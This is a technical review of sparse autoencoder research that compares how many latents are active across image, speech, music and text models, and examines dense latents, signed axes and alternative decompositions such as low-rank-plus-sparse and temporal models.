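With 2,000 patterns, individual units had higher lifetime sparseness for images, but the typical code had higher population sparseness for speech. These results are consistent with the averaging rule, which covers only average active shares, because neither result is about those averages. The share of inputs for which a unit was inactive had almost the same distribution in both models, so the average number of active units also had to be almost the same. The mean shares of active units differed by only 0.17 standard deviations, while the medians differed by 0.70.

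Two sets of inputs can have the same mean number of active units but different medians. If four speech segments activate 40, 40, 40 and 80 units, and four image patches activate 20, 60, 60 and 60, both means are 50, but the medians are 40 and 60. The lifetime score can differ between units that are active equally often, because it depends on the size of the responses. A unit that is active for two inputs out of 100 scores 0.66 if both responses are equal and 0.69 if one is ten times the other.

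Dodds and DeWeese compared speech and images on five population measures, and the differences were modest. The means differed by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and the medians by 0.35 to 0.70. A typical speech segment therefore needs somewhat fewer patterns than a typical image patch, but on average, speech needs hardly fewer than images.

Even this ranking depends on preprocessing. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 16×16-pixel patches and Olshausen and Field's approximate whitening filter, the image codes became considerably sparser. Whitening matters because the model has to reach a fixed reconstruction error. If one direction accounted for 97 percent of the variance, a single active unit could achieve that error for most inputs. After exact whitening, no direction dominates, so the model needs more active units.

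The learning method also affects how sparse the units are. In the larger dictionaries, a unit's lifetime sparseness correlated only weakly with how sparse the data were along its own pattern (−0.12 for speech and −0.30 for images). Competition between overlapping units had a larger effect and raised lifetime sparseness more for images than for speech.

Images and speech differed more reliably in how much sparseness varied from unit to unit. Image units had similar sparseness scores, while speech units covered a wide range and many had lopsided responses. Speech often contains harmonic stacks, which are bands of energy at regular multiples of one frequency, but rarely the opposite, broad noise with regularly spaced gaps. It also tends to start sharply and fade gradually. Images and speech may therefore differ more in how much sparseness varies across their features than in how many features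 are active on average.

### Hundreds of latents per image patch

Much larger differences appear in SAEs trained on network activations. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released *Prisma*, a toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs for image models. Many are for CLIP-B/32, which learns to match images with captions. This model represents an image with about 50 vectors, one for each patch and one for a CLS token that gathers information about the whole image. Each vector has 768 units, and each SAE has 49,152 latents.

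The researchers contrast more than 500 active latents per patch in CLIP with 12 to 74 per token in earlier SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model. They also cite an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, that activates 122,631 latents for a single CLS token. In the heading, they call vision sparsity "higher", meaning that L0 is higher and the codes are therefore *less* sparse.

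They trained one SAE on the image patches at each of CLIP's 12 layers, and ten of the 12 had an L0 above 768. These codes contain more active latents than the original vector has units, so they do not describe the activation more briefly. They also have far more active features than the 130 or so that the recovery condition allows for a dictionary of this size.

Training barely penalised activity in 11 of the 12 SAEs, where the weight on the L1 penalty was 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less. These SAEs explained 99 percent of the variance with about 760 to 1,010 active latents. The SAE at the second-to-last layer, whose weight was at least 300 times larger, explained 72 percent with 89 active latents. The high L0 of the other 11 may therefore result from combining near-perfect reconstruction with a weak penalty, rather than show how many features an image patch contains.

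### Testing four explanations

Joseph and colleagues suggest that images might be denser in information than text, that image patches cover more of the input than text tokens do, that the CLS token plays a special role, or that training methods borrowed from language suit images poorly.

Word frequencies follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. The researchers suggest that images lack such a distribution, but the latents of text models seem to inherit it. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs on models that search text and found that the frequencies of the latents roughly followed the same law as word frequencies. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, also found a lopsided distribution in a music model, where some latents were active in many clips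 but most were rarely active.

A power law does not determine L0, because making every latent ten times as common would multiply L0 by ten and preserve the power law. Clavié and colleagues set L0 to 16 in the text-search models. Images may still contain more information per patch than text does per token, but a difference in the shape of the frequency distribution would not by itself explain the gap.

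CLIP divides an image into about 50 pieces, whereas GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens at once. Joseph and colleagues multiply CLIP's 500 latents per piece by 50/1,024 to get about 25, which lies within GPT-2's per-token range. This compares a whole image, which produces about 25,000 activations, with a full 1,024-token passage, which produces 12,000 to 76,000. But 1,024 tokens is GPT-2's maximum input, not the amount of text that corresponds to one image. A 50-token caption would produce only 600 to 3,700 activations, so the image would still produce 7 to 42 times as many.

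The calculation also assumes that dividing a patch into 20 pieces would divide its L0 by 20. A latent for an edge might be active in only one piece, but a latent for dim lighting or a grassy background would probably be active in all of them. Training SAEs on versions of one model with different patch sizes would show how quickly L0 falls as patches get smaller.

For the Kandinsky encoder, the researchers divide 122,631 by 256 patches to get 479, then rescale to GPT-2's 1,024 tokens to get about 120. Together, the two steps divide the code for one vector, the CLS token, by 1,024. This would be reasonable if the CLS token replaced all the patch vectors, but the patches have their own codes, which the calculation leaves out.

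More latents become active on CLIP's CLS token as it gathers information. In the SAEs trained on all of CLIP's vectors, the token's L0 rose from 40 after the first layer to 1,189 after the last. However, its L0 was below the average for all vectors after every layer, including the last, where the average was 1,405. The CLS token therefore cannot explain why ordinary patches have such high L0.

The evidence for training methods as the explanation is much stronger, and it comes from Joseph and colleagues' own SAEs. They trained L1 and TopK SAEs on CLIP's CLS token. At the last layer, the L1 SAE used 386 latents and explained 65 percent of the variance, while the TopK SAE used 64 and explained 84 percent. Across the 12 layers, the L1 SAEs used 5 to 15 times as many latents but explained more variance at only two layers, by one percentage point each, so most of the extra latents were unnecessary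 for explaining variance.

### An image model with eight active latents

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE for another image model, DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. The version studied represents an image with 261 vectors, each with 768 units, as in CLIP-B/32. The SAE has 32,000 latents and explains more than 88 percent of the variance with L0 set to only eight.

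| Model and vectors | Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP patches, 11 layers | L1 | 758 to 1,008 | 99% |
| CLIP patches, second-to-last layer | L1, stronger penalty | 89 | 72% |
| CLIP CLS token, last layer | L1 | 386 | 65% |
| CLIP CLS token, last layer | TopK | 64 | 84% |
| DINO, all vectors, one layer | L1 | 530 | 90% |
| DINOv2, all vectors | BatchTopK | 8 | over 88% |

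Part of the difference between eight and 1,000 comes from the fidelity target, because each extra percentage point tends to need more latents than the last. Suppose the second-strongest latent explains a quarter as much variance as the strongest, the third a ninth as much, and so on. Eight latents would then explain 93 percent of the variance, but explaining 99 percent would take 60, and 99.9 percent about 600.

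Fidelity cannot explain the whole gap, however. One of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, used 530 latents to explain 90 percent of the variance, 66 times as many as Fel and colleagues used for a similar result. The contrast between CLIP and the DINO family cannot explain this gap either, because both models belong to the DINO family, although they do differ from each other.

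Patch size may contribute to the difference, since each DINOv2 patch covers about a fifth as much of the image as a CLIP patch. But even if L0 fell in proportion to area, it would drop from 500 latents per patch to about 100, not to eight.

The rest of the difference probably involves training. Joseph and colleagues trained their SAEs for one pass through the ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues trained for 50 passes and used a BatchTopK design, which avoids the shrinking effect of an L1 penalty. The comparison on CLIP's CLS token suggests that changing the type of SAE can reduce L0 at least sixfold without losing fidelity. To separate the remaining causes, someone would have to train both types of SAE on both models, for the same length of time and to the same error.

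A low L0 can also come from using coarser latents. Fel and colleagues required each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations, and approximated those activations with 128,000 cluster centres. This keeps the dictionary stable between training runs, but also lets a single vector resemble a complete activation. One latent might represent "rabbit on grass" where another dictionary would use separate latents for the rabbit, the fur and the grass. In the extreme case, an SAE could give every cluster of activations its own latent and reach an L0 of one, however many properties each activation combined. The DINOv2 result therefore shows that an image patch can be described with few latents, but not that the patch has only eight features.

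### Speech and music models

Most SAE studies of sound also choose L0 in advance. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) studied Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from speech by predicting hidden segments. They tried mean L0 values from 25 to 200 and chose 50 as a compromise between reconstruction, sparseness and efficiency. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that converts text into expressive speech. The table compares these studies with the music and text-search models.

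| Study | One vector represents | Latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavié and colleagues | A text token | 32,768 | 16 |
| Du and colleagues | A speech token | 4,096 | 32 |
| Aparin and colleagues | 20 milliseconds of sound | 6,144 | 50 |
| Singh and colleagues | About 20 milliseconds of music | 4,096 to 65,536 | 32 or 100 |

The researchers chose every number in the last column, so the column does not show that sound needs more features than text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), for example, assumes a fourfold difference between text and images. Its SAEs have 32 active latents for text models, 64 for models that combine text and images, and 128 for image models, on the grounds that images intuitively contain more information than one-sentence captions.

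Of the sound studies in the table, the text-to-speech one is the most directly comparable with the image studies. Du and colleagues report a normalised error of 0.129, so 32 latents explain about 87 percent of the variance. DINOv2 needs eight latents for a similar figure, and CLIP's CLS token needs 64 for 84 percent. The two image models differ more from each other in the number of latents they need than either does from the speech model. The 87 percent figure for speech may be somewhat too high, because the training data had only 400 texts, spoken in 20 voices with seven emotions.

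The choice of time unit is unusually important for sound, too. Whisper and HuBERT produce 50 vectors per second, so an L0 of 50 means 2,500 activations per second. For speech at three text tokens per second, GPT-2's SAEs would produce only 36 to 222 activations per second on the transcript. Many of the sound activations would be repeats, since a vowel or a hum lasts for several vectors. Aparin and colleagues found that most latents were active in less than 10 percent of 20-millisecond frames, while the share of recordings in which a latent was active at least once ranged from zero to 100 percent.

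A simple concept can involve a large part of the dictionary even when only 50 latents are active in each frame. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19 percent of the total, to stop a classifier from recognising the spoken letter "A". They note that in text models, removing tens of latents can be enough to erase a concept such as gender. They attribute the difference to redundancy and to the way speech sounds depend on many acoustic cues. Du and colleagues found that emotion in speech was also spread across multiple latents. A low L0 limits how many latents are active at one moment, but the same concept can activate different latents in different voices and contexts.

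### One method, three audio representations

When researchers don't fix L0, it varies widely even within audio. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained L1 SAEs on three audio compression systems, using the same ranges of dictionary sizes and penalty weights for each. The share of inactive latents was 55 to 95 percent for EnCodec, 65 to 98 percent for the system used by the music generator DiffRhythm, and 99.3 to 99.9 percent for WavTokenizer.

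In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, these shares would mean about 200 to 1,840 active latents for EnCodec, 80 to 1,430 for DiffRhythm and 4 to 29 for WavTokenizer. All three systems represent sound, so the type of data cannot explain the differences. Paek and colleagues suggest that WavTokenizer's tokens already separate features well. Its count may also be low because it describes sound with a limited set of codes. If an activation can take only 4,096 values, an SAE with 4,096 latents could give each value its own latent and reconstruct everything with an L0 of one.

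The researchers do not report reconstruction quality for each setting, so it is unclear how much of the variation in L0 comes from differences in fidelity.

EnCodec is also missing from Aparin and colleagues' main results, because they could not get a satisfactory sparse code for it. The number of latents ever active was close to the number of units in the original vector, so the SAE had not learned an overcomplete dictionary. Leaving EnCodec out is sensible in a study of interpretable latents, but if researchers tend to leave out models that SAEs describe poorly, published results will make sparse codes look more universal than they are.

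### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison between text, images and sound should measure L0 at the same fidelity, preferably at several levels. Otherwise, a difference such as 500 active latents for an image and 50 for a text could come from different points on two identical curves of L0 against fidelity. Researchers should also train a separate SAE for each fidelity level. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that changing the number of active latents after training can make TopK SAEs for DINOv2 worse at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs avoid this problem because an additional latent never increases their error.

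High explained variance is easier to reach for some models than for others. Dodds and DeWeese's point about whitening also applies here. If a few directions carry most of the variance, a few latents can explain it, whatever else the vector contains. For example, CLIP's CLS token starts out the same for every image, and after the second layer a TopK SAE explained 96 percent of the token's variance, although only 5 percent of the SAE's latents were ever active.

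Researchers could instead measure how well a network performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. In CLIP's last layer, the 64-latent code left out 16 percent of the CLS token's variance, yet the model's classification loss fell slightly, from 6.762 to 6.758. The missing variance was apparently not needed for classification, so an SAE that had to explain 99 percent of the variance would have used many latents for irrelevant details. However, setting the activations to zero raised the loss only to 6.908, so the scale is narrow. There is also no obvious way to compare a loss in image classification with a loss in text prediction.

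The SAE design, training time and dictionary size should also match across modalities. Johnson and colleagues found that measured sparseness in an image model rose with the number of model neurons, which ranged from 2 to 2,048. The ratio of latents to units probably matters as much as the total number of latents, since layers differ in width. The same settings may still suit one modality better than another, so researchers would need to put equal effort into tuning each SAE.

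SAE designs still differ greatly in how many latents they activate when reconstruction is very accurate. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained L1 and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final image vectors, with eight latents per vector dimension. When both left 0.2 percent of the variance unexplained, the L1 SAE had 45 percent of its latents active and the Matryoshka SAE had 25 percent. Both therefore had more active latents than the vector has dimensions, about 3.6 and 2.0 times as many.

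Researchers also need to agree on what they are counting. Zaigrajew and colleagues use "L0" for the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code, whereas it usually means a denser one. Their figures for TopK SAEs are also hard to interpret. They report that 95 percent of latents are zero, but with at most 64 of several thousand active, the share should be at least 98 percent.

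Researchers should report counts per vector alongside counts for whole inputs. For an image, they could report the average L0 per patch, the total number of activations and the number of different latents active in the image. If one background latent is active in 50 patches, it adds 50 to the total but only one to the number of different latents. Comparisons between text, images and sound should also use inputs that contain comparable information. A recording and its transcript are closer in content than a photograph and a random 1,024-token passage, although the recording also conveys the speaker's voice, mood and surroundings.

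The networks themselves are harder to match. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), conclusions about the geometry of text models do not automatically apply to other modalities, and two representations can share a label without having the same direction or causal role. Whisper learns to transcribe speech, CLIP learns to match images with captions, and GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so each may discard different information. Using a single model that processes several kinds of input would remove some of these differences.

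*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) trains a single SAE on both image and text activations, treating image patches and text tokens as equivalent units. If such an SAE fixed only the average L0 over a mixed batch, training could give more latents to images or to text, depending on where they reduced the error most. Researchers could then measure the difference in L0 between images and text rather than set it themselves. They would still have to put the activations on the same scale, because doubling the length of every image vector would quadruple the squared error on images and draw latents away from text.

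## Features that are active almost all the time

Because mean L0 is the sum of the latent densities, a sparse code can include a few latents that are active on a large share of inputs, as long as most of the others are rare. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 80, for example, 20 latents that are each active on half of all tokens would contribute 10 to L0. The other 16,364 would contribute 70, an average density of 0.43 percent. The 20 common latents would make up about 0.1 percent of the dictionary but account for an eighth of its activations.

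Training does little to prevent latents from being active almost all the time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the mean of the latents' densities, not their spread. One latent active on half the tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty latents active on 1 percent each, so training will keep the common latent if that latent reduces the error more than the fifty would.

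They tried a penalty that grows faster for common latents. In a simple form, it is

λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where pᵢ is the density of latent i and p₀ is the density at which the second term starts to dominate. If p₀ is 10 percent, a latent active on half the tokens costs 3.0 (before multiplying by λ), while fifty latents active on 1 percent cost 0.55 in total. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated the very common latents and raised the error only slightly. But the arithmetic also rewards an SAE for dividing one common latent into many rarer ones, and Smith and colleagues warn that the pieces may be just as hard to interpret. They are unsure whether researchers should remove these latents at all, since some may represent something the network uses.

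### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether common latents are a by-product of SAE training. They studied Gemma 2 2B and called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Their main test had four steps:

1. They trained an SAE on activations from layer 25, the model's last, and found the subspace that its dense latents span.
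2. They removed the part of every activation that lay in this subspace.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. As a control, they repeated the last two steps with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

Removing the dense subspace led to far fewer dense latents than removing the control subspace. This held for dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These were TopK SAEs, whose densities must add up to k, so the missing activity had to move to rarer latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training made little difference.

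Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations, and the SAE does not simply create new dense latents when those directions are removed. But the control matched the number of latents, not the variance. If the dense directions carry much more variance, removing any other part of the activations with as much variance might have had a similar effect. A control subspace with the same variance would make the test stronger.

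The test also concerns the whole subspace rather than individual latents. According to an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. We would expect this if sparseness normally determines which directions an SAE learns. When only one of two features is active, an SAE with a pair of latents rotated away from the features has to use both latents to describe the active one, so the sparseness penalty favours the correct pair. When both features are active on every token, the penalty is no higher for the rotated pair than for the correct one.

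### Two latents for one signed axis

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity (−1 for opposite directions, 1 for identical ones) between the two latents' encoder weights and between their dictionary vectors, then multiplied the two similarities. A latent's score is its highest product. An exactly opposite pair scores 1, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. Identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no duplicates. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also tended to have high scores in GPT-2, in other layers of Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

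The pairs arise because most SAEs do not allow negative values in their codes. Suppose a network represents a property by an amount a along a direction **d**, where a is positive for one extreme and negative for the other. A single non-negative latent can represent only half of this axis, but the SAE can cover the rest with a second latent pointing along −**d**. If a is 3, the two latents have the values (3, 0), and if a is −2, (0, 2).

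Neither latent in a pair has to be active very often, even if the axis matters on every token. Suppose the value a along the axis is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the SAE treats values within 0.5 of zero as zero. Each latent is then active on 31 percent of tokens, and neither is active on 38 percent. Dropping the small values loses only 3 percent of the variance along the axis. A 10 percent threshold for calling latents dense can therefore miss dense axes. If each latent in a pair is active on 6 percent of tokens, neither counts as dense, although the axis is active on 12 percent.

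A single latent could also represent the whole axis by encoding a + 2, with the SAE's constant offset subtracting 2**d** from every reconstruction. This latent would be active on 98 percent of tokens, with an average value of 2.0, whereas the pair's combined average is at most 0.8. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the pair.

Like an SAE latent's activation, a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. The visual neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses resemble the latent with a raised baseline, since their rates can rise or fall. However, such a neuron's two features seem unrelated rather than opposite, and its steady firing does not mean that either is common. Paired latents, by contrast, are both inactive when the axis is near zero, so they are dense only if the axis often takes large values. A neuron must also fire impulses to maintain its baseline, while an SAE's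 constant offset does not count towards L0.

Researchers can avoid using a pair of latents for the two sides of one axis by letting a latent take negative values. The SAE design in *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the scores are 3, −5, 1 and 2 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version with learned thresholds on both sides of zero, which lets L0 vary between tokens. The paper notes that splitting an axis uses twice as many dictionary entries and turns one coherent direction into two mutually exclusive latents.

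The evidence for signed latents is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the error by 30 to 40 percent on synthetic data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. On the real activations, however, AbsTopK produced more consistent dictionaries across training runs. Signed latents do not make dense features rarer. If two opposite latents are each active on 30 percent of tokens, merging them produces one latent active on 60 percent, while L0 stays the same.

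### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents for every layer.

| Kind | What the latents track or do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart |
| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts their activity only moderately well |
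| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | They may represent one very abstract property |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Some cover one letter, others a longer prefix |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | Others have almost no effect on uncertainty |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | They have no known meaning |

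Position latents are the easiest to understand. In 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, the researchers compared how strongly activations pointed along each dense latent with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. One paragraph latent did not respond to artificial line breaks within a paragraph, so it seemed to track real paragraphs instead of formatting. It makes sense that position latents are dense, because every token has a position and the model needs that information to predict, for example, when a sentence will end.

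The context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, and in many pairs the active latent changes when the topic does. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether these latents affect the model, Sun and colleagues pushed its activations towards one side of a pair and let it continue the text. Another language model then judged which side's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore act as temporary labels whose meaning depends on the text. However, they could also represent a general property that people find hard to name, which could produce the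 same result.

Nullspace latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, but some affect the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They do this through normalisation, a step that divides the activation by its overall size. Suppose an activation has a useful part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a nullspace part of length 4. The total length is 5, so normalisation shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the nullspace part, the useful part would have length 1 after normalisation. If the useful part favours one of two tokens by a score of 1.2 at length 0.6 and 2.0 at length 1, removing the nullspace part raises that token's probability from 77 to 88 percent, which lowers the entropy. Sun and colleagues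 found that removing the direction of one pair of nullspace latents lowered entropy, and that the effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

At layer 25, 40 percent of the dense latents were nullspace latents and 20 percent were alphabet latents. There were 21 alphabet latents, so the layer had about 105 dense latents in all. Each dense latent is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the layer's mean L0. Dense latents for position and word type were more common in early layers, and context-binding latents were more common in middle layers.

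Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The latents for the first principal component remained when the researchers changed L0 or the dictionary size, so neither setting explains them. The researchers suspect that some other dense latents are noisy blends of several sparse features.

Dense features also persisted in a much larger dictionary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of a network's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including features for content words, line breaks and commas. They were surprised that such features had survived, since large dictionaries tend to split common features into rarer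 ones. They found no opposite pairs, and even the features for likely and unlikely ends of sentences had a similarity of only −0.14. Opposite pairs may therefore be specific to methods that reconstruct activations, while dense features are more general.

### Dense features in an image model

The SAE that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 also had a few very common latents, even though only eight of its 32,000 latents were active on each token, an average density of 0.025 percent. Three latents were active across the whole data set at relatively low strength, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

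In earlier layers, a linear decoder could identify a patch's exact location, but by the last layers, the directions that represent position spanned only a plane. Fel and colleagues compare this to a change from place cells, neurons that each fire at one location, to neurons whose activity rises steadily along an axis. The first kind of code is sparse, because each of the 256 patch locations could have its own unit, while the second is dense, because every patch has some horizontal and vertical coordinate.

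Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" latents, which were active almost everywhere in an image except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, and became inactive when the researchers removed the object. They were among the three most important latents for recognising several kinds of animal. If a rabbit covers 56 of 256 patches, an Elsewhere latent could be active on the other 200. But if only one image in a thousand contains a rabbit, the latent's density would be below 0.1 percent. Another latent was active on the CLS token of every image and on no other token, so its density was 1 in 261, or 0.4 percent. A feature can therefore have a low density averaged over all tokens and still always be active in a particular setting.

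Fel and colleagues interpret Elsewhere latents as a form of negation, meaning "the object is present, but not here". But the activation maps would look much the same if DINOv2 encoded "this image contains a rabbit" in every patch and the SAE used other latents to represent that information in the rabbit's own patches. Checking the original activations in those patches for a general rabbit signal would help distinguish the two explanations.

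The dictionary was also less orthogonal than the linear representation hypothesis assumes. More pairs of vectors had large overlaps than in a random dictionary or one that spreads its vectors as evenly as possible. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Opposite vectors have the largest possible overlap in absolute value, but treating each pair as one signed axis removes this violation of near-orthogonality. The other large overlaps are stronger evidence against near-orthogonality, although some may arise because this SAE builds its dictionary from real activations, which tend to share directions.

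These findings led Fel and colleagues to propose that each token is a sum of convex mixtures. A convex mixture is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A patch showing a rabbit might be

**x** = (0.8 **rabbit** + 0.2 **fox**) + (0.7 **left** + 0.3 **right**)

with one mixture for the animal and another for position. Under this proposal, a concept is a reference point or a region around it, not a direction that can extend indefinitely. A mixture for position could be part of every token, which would explain why position is dense. The proposal also has a basis in the model's architecture. Each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network adds the outputs of several heads. But activations also include the outputs of other components, which need not be weighted averages.

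The evidence for the proposal is preliminary, and Fel and colleagues describe it as compatible with the proposal rather than proof of it. They found that mixtures of only ten reference points per image reconstructed that image's tokens as well as the SAE did. This comparison favours the mixtures, because their reference points were chosen separately for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. They also prove that the same activations can usually be split into mixtures in more than one way, so researchers cannot tell from a single layer's activations which mixtures the network uses.

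### Content that changes slowly in text

In text, a topic or a scene can last for hundreds of tokens. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so a latent for the topic adds one to L0 on every token even if the topic never changes. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to an assumption about language. An SAE's training penalty is a sum over tokens. If we read the penalty as the SAE's assumption about which codes are probable, then

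P(code 1, code 2, …, code T) = P(code 1) × P(code 2) × … × P(code T)

The code for one token provides no information about the next, and L0 has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

Language model activations fit neither assumption. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation. By chance, 500 unrelated vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions would explain only about 22 percent. Activations also varied along more dimensions later in the text, so later tokens may need more active features.

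Lubana and colleagues designed a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

**x**ₜ ≈ **Dp**ₜ + **Dn**ₜ

The predictable code **p**ₜ comes from comparing the current token with earlier ones. The novel code **n**ₜ describes the rest, and only this code has to be sparse. The researchers trained the method on a billion token activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text, it explained 79 percent of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17 percent of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66 percent. A component can be large without explaining much variance if it changes little from token to token.

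The researchers then separated the activations into slow and fast changes and measured how similarly each code arranged the tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 artificial stories, the predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases and mostly grouped tokens by word. This suggests ordinary SAEs describe the current word better than the situation around it.

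The method did not reconstruct activations better than an ordinary SAE, even though it could use earlier tokens and had no limit on activity in the predictable code. Its advantage is in how it organises the information. It also assumes that the novel parts of different tokens are independent, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

### A dense low-rank part plus a sparse part

These findings suggest a model that does not require every feature to be sparse:

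**x** ≈ **b** + a₁**u**₁ + … + aᵣ**u**ᵣ + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

The first group has a small number of directions, r, whose coefficients can be positive or negative and can all be nonzero on every token. It is called low-rank because it stays within r dimensions. The second group is an ordinary sparse code. Fel and colleagues liken DINOv2's mixture of common position latents and selective image latents to this kind of model, and Sun and colleagues call for methods that reserve capacity for dense subspaces. If all 105 or so dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B formed opposite pairs, r would be about 52, or 2 percent of the available dimensions.

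Dense, low-rank and slow are different properties. Position within a sentence is dense and may need only one direction, but it changes with every token. A topic changes slowly, but different topics can use different directions, so topics need not be low-rank. Temporal Feature Analysis separates slow, predictable content from fast content and does not restrict the predictable part to a few dimensions, so its results do not directly test the low-rank model.

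Several experiments could test it:

- **Compare codes of the same length.** An SAE with 80 active latents could compete with a model that has 10 dense directions and 70 active latents. Researchers would compare their errors on new text for several values of r. A few dense directions can help even when all the features are sparse, if some directions carry most of the variance. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on synthetic activations that have only sparse features but the same variance in every direction as the real ones. The low-rank model gains support only if dense directions help more with the real activations.
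- **Retrain from different starting points.** The dense subspace should stay the same, as it did for common latents in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Within that subspace, individual directions may still rotate freely.
- **Try to split the dense part.** A much larger dictionary, or the penalty that Smith and colleagues used, could replace a dense direction with many rare latents. If the rare latents have clear meanings and separate effects on the network, the dense direction was probably a blend. If they merely divide a continuous scale into arbitrary pieces, the dense description is better.
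- **Intervene on each part.** Changing the dense coefficients for position should alter the model's behaviour in ways that depend on position, while removing sparse directions with the same total variance should not. In language models, researchers would also need to hold normalisation fixed in some runs, because removing any large component changes the scale of everything else.

Even a successful test could leave it unclear which features belong in the low-rank part and which in the sparse part. If a rare feature's direction lies mostly within the dense subspace, the low-rank part can represent it without a sparse latent, and the reconstruction error will not reveal the mistake.

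## Continuous quantities: when a feature has more than one dimension

DINOv2's position latents were dense because every patch has a position. Every edge also has an orientation, but an SAE can divide the possible angles among dozens of latents that each respond to a narrow range. Each latent is then rarely active, and the code looks like a list of separate concepts even though it describes only orientation.

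### One angle, many latents

An edge has the same orientation after a turn of 180 degrees, so orientation forms a loop. Suppose a network represents an edge at angle θ by the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which lies on a circle in two of the network's dimensions. Doubling the angle puts 0 and 180 degrees at the same point. An SAE could cover this circle with any number of evenly spaced dictionary vectors. With four or more, every point on the circle is a weighted sum of two neighbouring vectors, with no negative weights. The table compares three such dictionaries, assuming all angles are equally common.

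| Latents | Range each latent covers | Latent density | L0 | Average total activity | Lifetime S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 50% | 2 | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 30° | 17% | 2 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 36 | 10° | 5.6% | 2 | 1.003 | 0.96 |

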